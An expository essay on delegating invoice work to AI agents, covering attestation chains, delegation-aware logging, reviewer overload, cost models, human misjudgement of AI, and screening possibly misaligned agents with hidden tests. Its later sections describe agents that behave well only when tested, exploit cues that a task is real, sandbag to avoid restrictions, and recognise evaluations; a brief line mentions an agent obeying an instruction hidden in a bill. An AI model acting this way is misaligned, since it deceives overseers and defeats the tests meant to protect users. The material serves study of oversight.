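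The intent behind an instruction can also get lost as agents pass it on. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent in a long chain will carry out any request its safety rules allow, without checking whether it still serves the original purpose. The firm might ask for "all overdue bills" but mean only the undisputed ones, and the second agent might never learn this.

One proposal is for each agent in a chain of delegation to monitor the next and attest that it has done so. The first agent checks the second agent's work, writes a short report with a quality score and the resources used, signs it cryptographically and sends it to the firm with its own results. The firm checks the first agent's work directly and uses the signed reports to check that the first agent verified the rest. Responsibility is assigned along the same chain. If the second agent causes a loss, the firm holds the first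 agent's side liable, and that side can then claim against the second.

A signature proves who sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true. Suppose the second agent misreads 3% of invoices, and the first agent signs a report saying that it checked every invoice and that its checks catch 90% of errors. The firm would expect wrong payments on 0.3% of invoices, at an average cost of $1.20 per invoice. If the first agent had checked only one invoice in five, its signature would still be valid, but 2.46% of invoices would be paid wrongly, at an average cost of $9.84 per invoice.

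Tomašev and colleagues say that the firm must be able to trust the first agent's ability to verify, and suggest that a trusted third party certify its monitoring process. But certifying that an agent can monitor doesn't ensure that it will keep doing so when monitoring takes a lot of resources. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models this problem. Its supervisory agents are self-interested and get a clearer view of the workers' performance only by putting more resources into monitoring, so the principal has to give them an incentive to monitor. Supervision can strengthen the workers' incentives, but it creates a second agency problem between the principal and the supervisor. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

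The attestation scheme and Ray's model are theoretical, and neither paper tests its ideas on working systems. A firm that relied on attestations would be wise to recheck some of the second agent's readings itself. It would also need to see the readings from before the first agent corrected any, because it can't measure the second agent's error rate from the corrected versions.

### Tracing actions to one delegation

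After a bad payment, the firm will want to know everything the agent did under the same instruction. Ordinary logs often can't show this. Mishra and Sharad (2026) explain in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an audit log records who did what to which file, and an execution trace records which step triggered which, but neither has a field for the delegation that authorised the step.

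Suppose the accounts manager asks the agent to pay March's invoices, and the purchasing manager asks the same agent to update the supplier list. Over the next hour the agent reads contracts, opens the bank-details file and posts messages for both jobs. If it copies a bank account number to an outside address, the log shows the copying but not which job it belonged to. An investigator could group the events by time, by software tool or by trace, and might get a different answer each way. Mishra and Sharad prove that the logs can't determine which job each event belonged to, because two different assignments of events to jobs can leave exactly the same records. The proof is short, and the result almost follows from the log having no field for the job, but it does show that an investigator who groups events in these ways is guessing.

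They set out what a log needs instead:

- Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation it was performed under.
- The log keeps authority separate from cause and effect, since one delegation may cover many unconnected actions and one chain of actions may involve several delegations.
- When an agent delegates further, the new delegation is linked to its parent, so that an investigator can retrieve the whole family.
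- Different software tools describe actions in the same few words, such as read, write, share and invoke.

A session number doesn't meet these requirements, because retries and additional agents start new sessions. Letting the agent fill in the identifier isn't safe either, because a compromised agent could enter the identifier of a harmless delegation. Mishra and Sharad propose that a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and its tools, issue the identifier and tie it to an authenticated person or service. If the identifier is missing, the gateway would record the delegation as unknown.

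Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to compare their scheme with common ways of grouping events. In one workflow, a typical delegation's events were split across 35 groups with no causal links between them. One of the usual methods recovered only 6% of a typical delegation's events. Two others typically recovered all of them but mixed in events from other delegations. Their own scheme avoids these mistakes by construction for actions that pass through the gateway, so the simulation mainly shows how badly the usual methods can fail under conditions chosen to strain them.

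The gateway does not record actions that bypass it, and the log does not show why the agent acted. If the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a bill, the log lists the resulting actions under the firm's delegation, like any others. The log can still show a change worth investigating, such as an invoice agent opening payroll files for the first time although nobody has widened its instructions.

### Reviewers' capacity

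Good logs and clear reasoning don't help if nobody has time to read them. The best available evidence on this limit is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of the software company whose engineers had to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

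By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's own output by 1.46, but they caution that the exact size of this gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers seem to have reached a limit on how many pull requests they could review carefully, although some may have approved without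 commenting because an automated reviewer had already raised the important points.

The usual quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more automated and perhaps more lenient. Reversals are better evidence, but they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company's official target, merged pull requests per engineer, did not reflect the change in review at all. Work that counted toward the target crowded out review, which the target omitted, much as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict.

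An accounts department could run into the same limit. Suppose four clerks can properly check 10,000 invoices a month, and the agent's volume doubles to 20,000. The clerks can still check only half properly, but they might approve the rest at a glance and report that they checked everything. If the glances catch nothing, the catch rate falls from 90% to 45% while the reported checking rate stays at 100%. With an error rate of 0.5%, the firm would expect 10 wrong payments to get through, at a cost of $4,000, but 55 would get through, at a cost of $22,000. The firm would lose just as much if the clerks openly left half the invoices unchecked, but it would know to expect the loss.

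Sending people more alerts doesn't solve this. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests for approval start to approve by habit, and they recommend interrupting people only for uncertain or critical cases. The software company turned to automated reviewers instead. These cost less but may add less than they appear to, because a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may misread the same bills, and by the informativeness principle its approval is then worth little. The researchers advise companies to set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without a person looking at them. The invoice firm would therefore treat its clerks' time as fixed in the short run and decide which invoices should get it.

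## Deciding whether the task is worth delegating

Before dividing its clerks' time among the agent's invoices, the firm has to decide whether to give the agent the work at all. In the simplest case, the agent gets a fixed share p of invoices wrong and behaves the same whether or not anyone checks it.

### Comparing the costs

The firm's staff cost $8 an invoice, including their errors. The agent's cost depends on p and on whether a clerk checks the result:

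- Unchecked, an invoice costs 1 + 400p, which is the agent's $1 plus the expected loss from errors.
- Checked, it costs 4 + 40p, because the check adds $3 and one error in ten still gets through.

A check costs 3 and prevents an expected loss of 360p, so it saves money when p is above 3/360, or about 0.83%. In symbols, the condition is p > c / (qL). Delegating with checks costs 4 + 40p, which equals the staff cost of 8 when the error rate is 10%.

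| Error rate | Cheapest option | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.83% | Delegate and check nothing | $1.00 to $4.33 |
| 0.83% to 10% | Delegate and check everything | $4.33 to $8.00 |
| Above 10% | Keep the task with staff | $8.00 |

If checking were impossible, the firm would have to stop delegating the work once p passed 1.75%. The option to check therefore makes a much less accurate agent worth using.

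The careful agent, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the skimming agent, with 3%, fall in different regions.

| | Unchecked | Every invoice checked |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | $3.00 | $4.20 |
| Skimming agent | $13.00 | $5.20 |

Checking the careful agent wastes $1.20 per invoice, while not checking the skimming agent wastes $7.80. Over 10,000 invoices, that adds up to $12,000 in the first case and $78,000 in the second.

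The middle region also depends on how many errors the checks catch. If overworked clerks catch only 45% of errors, checking everything is the cheapest option only when the error rate is between about 1.67% and 1.82%. Below that range the checks cost more than they save, and above it using staff instead of the agent is cheaper. A firm with overworked reviewers may therefore have almost no use for an agent that needs checking.

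Checking some invoices and not others is never the cheapest option here. If the firm checks a share a of the invoices, each one costs on average

1 + 400p + a(3 − 360p).

The cost changes by the same amount with every extra check, so if the first check is worth making, the last one is too. A firm therefore needs another reason to check only some invoices. It might do so to deter an agent that responds to checks or to estimate p, or it might have too few clerks to check everything.

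Suppose the clerks can check only half the invoices and the agent skims. Delegating all the work and checking half of it costs $9.10 an invoice, which is more than having staff do the work. If the firm delegates only the half that the clerks can check and leaves the rest to staff, the average falls to $6.60. In this case, the shortage of reviewers should limit how much the firm delegates, as well as how much it checks.

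### Beliefs, values and reach

A single error rate combines several things that a principal may not know. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the match between its values and the principal's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options open to it. An invoice agent might misjudge whether a bill is genuine. It might judge correctly but give more weight to clearing the queue than the principal does. Or it might have access to accounts that clerks cannot use.

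They first ask when a principal should be willing to delegate any decision whatsoever. If the agent shares her values, a theorem that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021 gives the answer. She should delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity X to be at least t, she expects at least t as well:

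E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two possible states of the world, which we can take to be an invoice being genuine or false. The principal considers the two equally likely. The right decision, to pay or to reject, gains 1 and the wrong one loses 1, so on her own she expects 0 from either. When the invoice is genuine, the agent is 80% confident that it is, so it expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from paying and −0.6 from rejecting, and it pays. When the invoice is false, the agent is 90% confident that it is, so it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from rejecting and −0.8 from paying, and it rejects. Delegating is therefore worth 1 to the principal, because the agent always makes the right decision even though it is never certain.

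A firm can lose money by letting an overconfident agent make every decision. Suppose the agent considers each of a group of bills 90% likely to be genuine, but only 70% of them are. If a correct payment gains the firm $1 and a wrong one loses $1, the firm still gains an average of 40 cents per bill when the agent pays them. If a wrong payment loses $4, the agent still pays because it expects an average gain of 50 cents, but the firm loses an average of 50 cents. The firm should let this agent decide in the first case but not in the second.

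The condition is stricter when values may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal can safely delegate every decision only if, after learning the agent's beliefs and values, she would rank every pair of acts as the agent does. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the available acts are varied enough. The condition is needed because delegating every decision includes delegating the choice between any two acts that they would rank differently.

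But a firm doesn't need to delegate every possible decision to its invoice agent, and over a narrower range of decisions, a disagreement may never make delegating the worse choice. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who will face only bets on rain and whose agent is far too cautious. The agent puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when there will be none. She would sometimes want to take a bet that the agent refuses, but she never does worse by delegating than by using her own 50% estimate.

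A firm can apply the same reasoning to each kind of invoice separately. Suppose nine invoices in ten come from regular suppliers, and the agent gets 0.2% of those wrong but 12% of the ones from new suppliers. A firm that knew only the average error rate of 1.38% would check every invoice, at a cost of $4.55 an invoice. If the firm leaves the regular suppliers' invoices unchecked and gives the new suppliers' invoices to staff, the average cost falls to $2.42.

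Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, reach a similar conclusion about an AI that may be hostile. In their example, a designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The designer gives the AI a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. A helpful AI might identify exactly the patients who need treatment, but a hostile one could report that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. This report is consistent with the known figure, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, but it could lead the designer to treat the whole larger group when none of them need it.

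The designer can't detect the lie, so the remaining protection is to limit how many patients the AI's advice can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the new attribute singles out only 1% of them, the AI can cause the wrong treatment for at most that 1%. This limit also reduces the possible benefit. When the need for treatment in a group is clearly low or clearly high, benefit and harm change at a constant rate, so a designer who takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases should give the AI either full information about that group or none. As the designer becomes more pessimistic, the AI loses its influence one group at a time.

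Reach affects which decisions an agent faces. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can open the same three and two more that contain only gains. They have the same beliefs and values. Alice gains about 0.67 per box on average and Bob gains 1.90, so she does better by delegating to him, even if he keeps a small fee. But greater reach can also make things worse. If the invoice agent can change suppliers' bank details, its mistakes can cost far more than $400, which is a reason to cap its payments.

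Herrmann and colleagues compare the principal and the agent using a score that counts a missed gain as a loss. This score can mislead when the two face different problems. An agent that took four out of ten sure gains of $1 would score worse than a principal who had no opportunities, although delegating would make her $4 richer. Comparing average payoffs, or average costs as in the invoice example, avoids this.

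The framework also assumes that both parties have coherent beliefs and choose whatever maximises their expected payoff. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds for neural networks. They argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify with a rational and transparent agent, it must be harder with an opaque one. This supports their warning against universal delegation better than it supports narrow delegation, because an agent that behaves inconsistently may fail on a kind of bill it used to handle well.

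### When the worker decides whether to delegate

So far the firm has made every decision. In many workplaces, though, the employee responsible for a task decides whether to give it to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice. The worker chooses a probability of delegating and a level of checking effort s. If she finds an error in the AI's work, she redoes the task herself. A delegated task then succeeds with probability

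A + (1 − A) · φ(s) · W,

where A and W are the AI's and the worker's chances of getting the task right, and φ(s) is the chance that her checking reveals an AI error. More effort always reveals more errors, but with diminishing returns. The worker weighs success and failure against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work.

Her payoff changes at a constant rate with the share of work she delegates, so she does best by delegating all of it or none. Huang and colleagues find three possible outcomes: she does everything herself, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. A small change in her abilities can move her abruptly from one to another.

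Their illustrative figures show the jump. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. For a worker who can't spot AI errors at all, delegating reduces the expected value of the task by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. If her effort cost is 1.3, she does the task herself. If it is 1.5, she delegates everything and is better off by 0.1. The institution then loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and saves only 0.45 in effort costs, so it is worse off by 2.15.

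A better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the same worker loses only 0.7 from the lower chance of success when she delegates. Someone who values avoiding the effort at 1 now switches from doing the work to delegating it unchecked. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses 1.0.

Being better at checking can have the same effect. With the same figures and the original AI, a worker whose effort costs 1.1 starts to delegate once she can catch about 30% of the AI's errors. Delegated work then succeeds only about 73% of the time, less often than if she had done it herself. The institution benefits only when workers are much better at checking than this.

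Huang and colleagues chose these figures to make the effects visible. The change is abrupt because the payoff changes at a constant rate. When they add a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes more gradual. Workers may still delegate more than the institution would like.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues use the model to warn about this pattern, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases. They present the exercise as a demonstration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

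The invoice firm can expect a similar conflict with its clerks. Suppose a clerk loses $20 of her bonus for each wrong payment she is responsible for, and checking an invoice takes effort she values at $3. She gains from checking only if the error rate is above 16.7%, while the firm wants her to check once it reaches 0.83%. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checks directly, where the institution can observe them, leads more workers to check and reduces the harm. The firm would have to reward something harder than ticking a box, since clerks can approve invoices at a glance.

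### How people misjudge an agent

A firm that knew p could settle all this with arithmetic, but until it has checked enough invoices to estimate p, it has to rely on somebody's judgement of the agent. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how good such judgements are. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants first made nine choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, for small sums of real money. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make on behalf of a busy human user in each of the same problems and one new one. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

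| Problem | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100, at a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days in place of 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

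In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. On a scale where 0 means the prediction matched the human average and 1 means it matched the AI, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the wager, participants expected the AI to risk slightly more than people did, but it risked about a third as much.

Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Memory of their earlier answers can't fully explain this, because generous participants also predicted a generous AI in the new problem, which they had never answered. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made more accurate predictions. In a later experiment, 300 new participants projected their own choices onto other humans to a similar degree.

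Nobody in these experiments delegated anything, so He and colleagues use a model to work out the consequences. In their model, the cost of a wrong choice grows with the square of the error. If the AI's bias averages out across problems, a user expects delegation to cost

r² × (loss from the AI's bias) + (1 − ρ)² × (loss from the AI's ignoring the user's own tastes).

Here r is the share of the AI's bias that the user anticipates, and ρ is how far the user projects personal tastes onto the AI. The experiment's median estimates are about 0.15 for r and 0.4 for ρ. At those values, a user would perceive only about 2% of the first loss and 36% of the second, and would delegate too often.

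The model also implies that a better-aligned AI can leave such users worse off. Suppose a user anticipates half the AI's bias, and so perceives a quarter of the loss. Without the AI, the user would follow a default choice with an expected loss of 100, because the effort of studying the problem would outweigh that loss. If the AI's true loss is 420, the user perceives 105 and avoids it. If developers reduce the true loss to 380, the user perceives 95, delegates, and loses 380 instead of 100.

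These errors may be larger or smaller with newer models. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without written reasoning or any information about the user. He and colleagues accept that later models may behave more as people expect, but they think users will continue to project their own tastes onto AI, because a single AI answer can't match what every user would choose.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who were more confident that an AI would be right were more likely to let it decide. Helping to design an agent may add to that confidence. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped design agents to represent their preferences and judged them after limited testing that mostly ended well. The study suggests that this experience may have led them to trust the agents too much, though they may also have wanted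 to please the researchers.

People can also delegate too little. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that bargained better than people. In one game the AI suggested offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in a third it could act for the player. More participants preferred the AI that suggested offers (44%) than the one that could act for them (19%). But the groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI could act, because players often changed or ignored good suggestions from the other two. Zhu and colleagues caution that this was one stylised game. It also posed little risk of the rare but serious mistake that might justify keeping control.

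The invoice firm could make either mistake. Suppose it knows that the agent either reads carefully or skims, and gives skimming a probability x. An invoice then costs an average of 3 + 10x dollars if nobody checks it and 4.20 + x dollars if a clerk does, so the firm should check every invoice when x is above about 13%. A manager who would never skim might put x at 5% and order no checks. If the true probability is 50%, the firm will pay an average of $8.00 an invoice, the same as its staff cost, instead of the $4.70 it would pay with checks. A manager who refuses to delegate gives up at least $2.80 an invoice, because even the skimming agent costs only $5.20 with checks.

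## Testing an agent whose aims are unknown

The firm could test whether the agent reads carefully or skims by giving it 1,000 old invoices that its clerks have already settled. A careful agent would get about 5 of them wrong and a skimming agent about 30, so the firm could easily tell them apart. This works because neither agent treats old invoices differently from new ones.

An agent whose aims oppose the firm's might behave differently in a test than with real money. Suppose it wants to send money to a particular account and can tell that the test invoices are old. Misdirecting a test payment would move no money and would probably get the agent removed from the job, so it handles every test invoice correctly and waits for real ones. Its perfect score is evidence that it can do the work, but not of how it will behave with real money.

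### Hiding the test from the agent

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a principal who doesn't know whether an AI agent is aligned with her or misaligned. She can only run simulated tasks and then decide whether to give the agent one real task. She cannot punish the agent or restrict what it does once she deploys it. On each task, the agent takes a good action or a bad one.

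| Result of the real task | Principal | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | G | G | −1 |
| Bad action | −1 | −1 | R |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G and R are both positive. The −1 in the top right is a deliberate worst case, in which the misaligned agent would rather never get the real task than do it properly. If it preferred doing the task properly to not getting it, the principal could induce it to behave well almost every time.

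An agent that recognises tests takes the good action in all of them, whatever its aims, so the principal learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore let the principal impose what economists call imperfect recall. She starts the agent from the same saved state in every test, so it remembers no earlier task, and she makes the simulated task look exactly like the real one. The agent knows how many tests there are but not whether it is in one.

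Because every task looks the same to the agent, it has to take the good action with the same probability p each time. Suppose the principal deploys it only if it takes the good action in all N tests. A misaligned agent that always takes the bad action never gets the real task and ends up with 0. One that always takes the good action gets the real task, does it properly and ends up with −1. By mixing the two it can expect

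pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p],

which is largest when

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The misaligned agent therefore takes the bad action in some tests, which reveals that it is misaligned. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. The agent also takes the good action in some real tasks, which they call the disciplining effect. If R is 9, it has a 15% chance of passing 9 tests and about a 1 in 90,000 chance of passing 99. If R is 99, it still has a 14% chance of passing 99 tests. So the number of tests the principal needs depends on how much the agent has to gain, which she may not know.

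Her preferences determine which effect is more useful. In the invoice example, the error rate must be below 1.75% for unchecked delegation to beat using staff, so the firm gains from deploying a misaligned agent only if the agent behaves well more than 98.25% of the time. The agent will never behave well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because beyond that it would do better by not being deployed. Both conditions can hold only if R is above about 56. Below that, the firm should just try to screen the agent out, and with enough tests the firm will almost always succeed.

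When R is higher, the principal can do better than screening by accepting an imperfect record. She sets a pass mark just below R/(R + 1), and with many tests the misaligned agent behaves slightly better than the pass mark requires. She then deploys both kinds of agent and gains from both.

### A simplified calculation

A simplified illustration shows how much protection hidden tests can give without any assumption about what the agent wants. Suppose it misbehaves with probability d on each task, cannot tell tasks apart, and faces n tests before one real task. The principal rejects it if it misbehaves in any test. The chance that it passes them all and then does harm is

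d(1 − d)ⁿ.

An agent with a small chance d of doing harm on each task usually passes the tests but seldom does harm afterward, while one with a large d seldom passes. The chance that an agent passes all n tests and then does harm on the next task is highest when d = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 3.9% for 9 tests and 0.37% for 99. The chance of passing is higher, since an agent with d = 1% passes all 99 tests 37% of the time.

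The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent cannot distinguish a test from the real task, even slightly.
- It misbehaves at the same rate on every task, independently of the others. An agent that misbehaves only on invoices above $50,000 will pass any test made up of smaller ones.
- The principal recognises every bad action in a test. A clerk who missed one error in ten at random would raise 0.37% only to 0.41%, but an agent that could predict which errors the clerk misses would always pass.
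- The agent does not change between the tests and the real task.
- There is only one real task.

The last assumption matters a lot to a firm with 10,000 invoices a month. If an agent with d = 1% passes its 99 tests and nobody checks its work, it will make about 100 bad payments a month, costing $40,000. The average is 37 bad payments a month if we include the cases in which the agent fails the tests and so makes none. The firm would need about 3,700 tests to reduce that worst-case average to one.

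### Testing without commitment

So far the principal has announced the number of tests and the pass mark in advance and kept to them. Chen and colleagues also ask what happens if she is not bound by the announcement. Screening still works, because with enough tests she wants to deploy an agent with a perfect record and reject one that has failed. The extra gain from disciplining disappears, because if misaligned agents behaved well enough to be worth deploying, she would deploy them whatever their test results, and they would then have no reason to behave well.

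A principal who cannot erase the agent's memory could instead hide the real task by varying the number of tests. For example, she could draw a random number between 0 and 99 and deploy the agent after that many good actions. The misaligned agent does best by misbehaving on its first task, which is real only 1% of the time. But when she draws zero, she has to deploy an untested agent. Unless something binds her to do so, she will test it instead, and the agent will anticipate this. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment or imperfect recall, tests do not help her in this model, so she can only deploy or reject the agent based on her initial estimate of its alignment.

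The test thus depends mainly on imperfect recall, which may be difficult to arrange in practice. The task must be easy to simulate and to grade, and the simulation must do no harm. Copying a total from a bill meets these conditions better than running a year-long negotiation with a supplier. An agent may also behave less well if it expects that the principal will test another agent with the same aims if it fails. And if some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, it may be wrong to run them repeatedly with altered memories.

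### Hints that a task is real

An agent may notice clues about whether a task is real or a test. Suppose every real invoice has a recent date, but each of 99 test invoices has one only with probability s. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a recent date risks detection in fewer tests, and the simplified calculation becomes d(1 − sd)ⁿ.

| Chance that a test invoice looks real | Largest chance of passing and then doing harm |
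|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can commit to her policy can still screen almost perfectly despite such hints, provided that every hint the agent might see has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. A misaligned agent must misbehave after at least one hint, because otherwise deployment would have negative value for it. With enough tests, that hint appears many times, and the agent almost certainly reveals that it is misaligned. But the proof only covers the limit as the number of tests grows to infinity. In the table, a hint that is ten times rarer in tests requires about ten times as many tests for the same protection.

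The guarantee can fail if the agent sometimes gets proof that a task is real, such as a bank's confirmation that money has moved. In one version of the model, screening works only if such proof accompanies fewer than 1/(R + 1) of real tasks, or 10% when R is 9. Otherwise, a misaligned agent can behave perfectly when it is unsure and misbehave only when it has proof.

### An agent that fails on purpose

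The misaligned agent in this model wants to pass its tests. But an agent might prefer to fail if the principal restricts high-scoring agents more tightly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a working paper marked preliminary, bases its theory on the premise that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose but cannot fake an ability it lacks.

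In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the principal knows neither the agent's aims nor its abilities. She commits to a rule that links what the agent shows before deployment to the rewards or permissions it receives afterwards. What it shows may be a test score, a request for approval, its answers in an interview or its conduct on probation. Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for such rules. If any rule can achieve an outcome, so can a rule under which the agent does best by truthfully disclosing its aims and abilities and then acting as the principal recommends. She can therefore limit her search to rules of this kind, though even the best of them may give a poor result.

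Such a rule also has to deter an agent from lying and then disobeying. For example, an invoice agent might hide that it can change suppliers' bank details, receive the unrestricted access that the firm gives only to agents that can't, and then change those details.

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent wants to exceed it by a bias b. The principal can't see the right action, but she can cap the agent's action. If the agent is able to take any action in this range, the best cap is 1 − b, because that equals the average right action in the cases where the cap binds. A more biased agent should therefore get a tighter cap.

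Suppose a weak agent can go no higher than 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong agent can go to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The principal would like to cap the weak agent at 0.8 and the strong one at 0.6. But the strong agent would then fail its tests on purpose to get the looser cap, so the best she can do is give both the same cap. If the biases are swapped, she wants a cap of 0.9 for the strong agent and 0.6 for the weak one. The weak agent can't pass the strong agent's tests, so testing works as well as already knowing which agent she has.

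Testing for ability helps most when more capable agents are also better aligned, but developers worry about the opposite case. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards as a model's tested capabilities rise. If a low score leaves a model with more freedom, such a policy gives a misaligned model a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to training that removed the ability. They add that this pattern can arise even if a model doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain models whenever they detect misconduct, any remaining misconduct will be the kind they failed to detect.

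### Alignment and interpretability

A principal may also have to choose between an agent that is better aligned on average and one whose aims she understands better. Bergemann and colleagues study this choice with the same kind of cap. By "interpretability" they mean how certain the principal is about the agent's bias, whatever the source of that certainty. The expected loss from an agent with no cap is the average squared bias, which equals the square of the mean bias plus its variance. Within a certain range, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of that sum.

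Suppose one training method produces an agent with a known bias of 0.3. Another produces an agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42, and the principal doesn't know which. The second agent's mean bias is lower, at 0.24, but the average squared bias is 0.09 for both agents. The principal would therefore be indifferent between them without a cap, and the best cap for either is 0.7. With that cap, the expected loss is 0.054 for the predictable agent and 0.047 for the unpredictable one. The unpredictable agent's loss is lower because the cap restrains it when its bias is high and leaves it useful freedom when its bias is low.

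Understanding an agent is still useful once it has a cap. In the same model, improving either alignment or interpretability makes improving the other more valuable. A better-aligned agent gets a looser cap, which leaves more room for an unexpected bias to do damage. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised, and the exact comparison depends on losses growing with the square of the error, unlike the loss from a wrong payment of a fixed $400.

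In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) proposes an extension in which the agent's aims and abilities can change and its current behavior affects its later permissions.

### Can current models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. One way to measure it is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes a study with OpenAI of one experimental training run. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. Some of the models he discusses wrote about what the grader wanted, or searched for the file that would score them.

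A model may reason more about how someone might score or oversee it even when its training isn't aimed at passing safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3 and newer OpenAI models during training meant to improve their capabilities. They found that this reasoning increased over parts of that training, even in games.

Later figures show no steady rise. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol verbalized awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The *Claude Opus 4.8* system card reports that the model mentioned tests more often than Anthropic's other recent models, although one of Anthropic's own measures showed the opposite.

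A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Bergemann and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 can tell tests from deployment when asked, but rarely writes that it is being tested in the more realistic tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from real ones. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this internal distinction is only weakly or variably related to what a model writes.

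Another method is to ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest.

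These scores measure what a model can do when asked, and Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a particular company's work. An average score also doesn't show how often a test looks as real as the tasks on which the agent would misbehave, which is the figure that matters most in the table of hints. A model with a score of 0.89 might still be fooled by one test in ten, or it might recognize a few real tasks with certainty.

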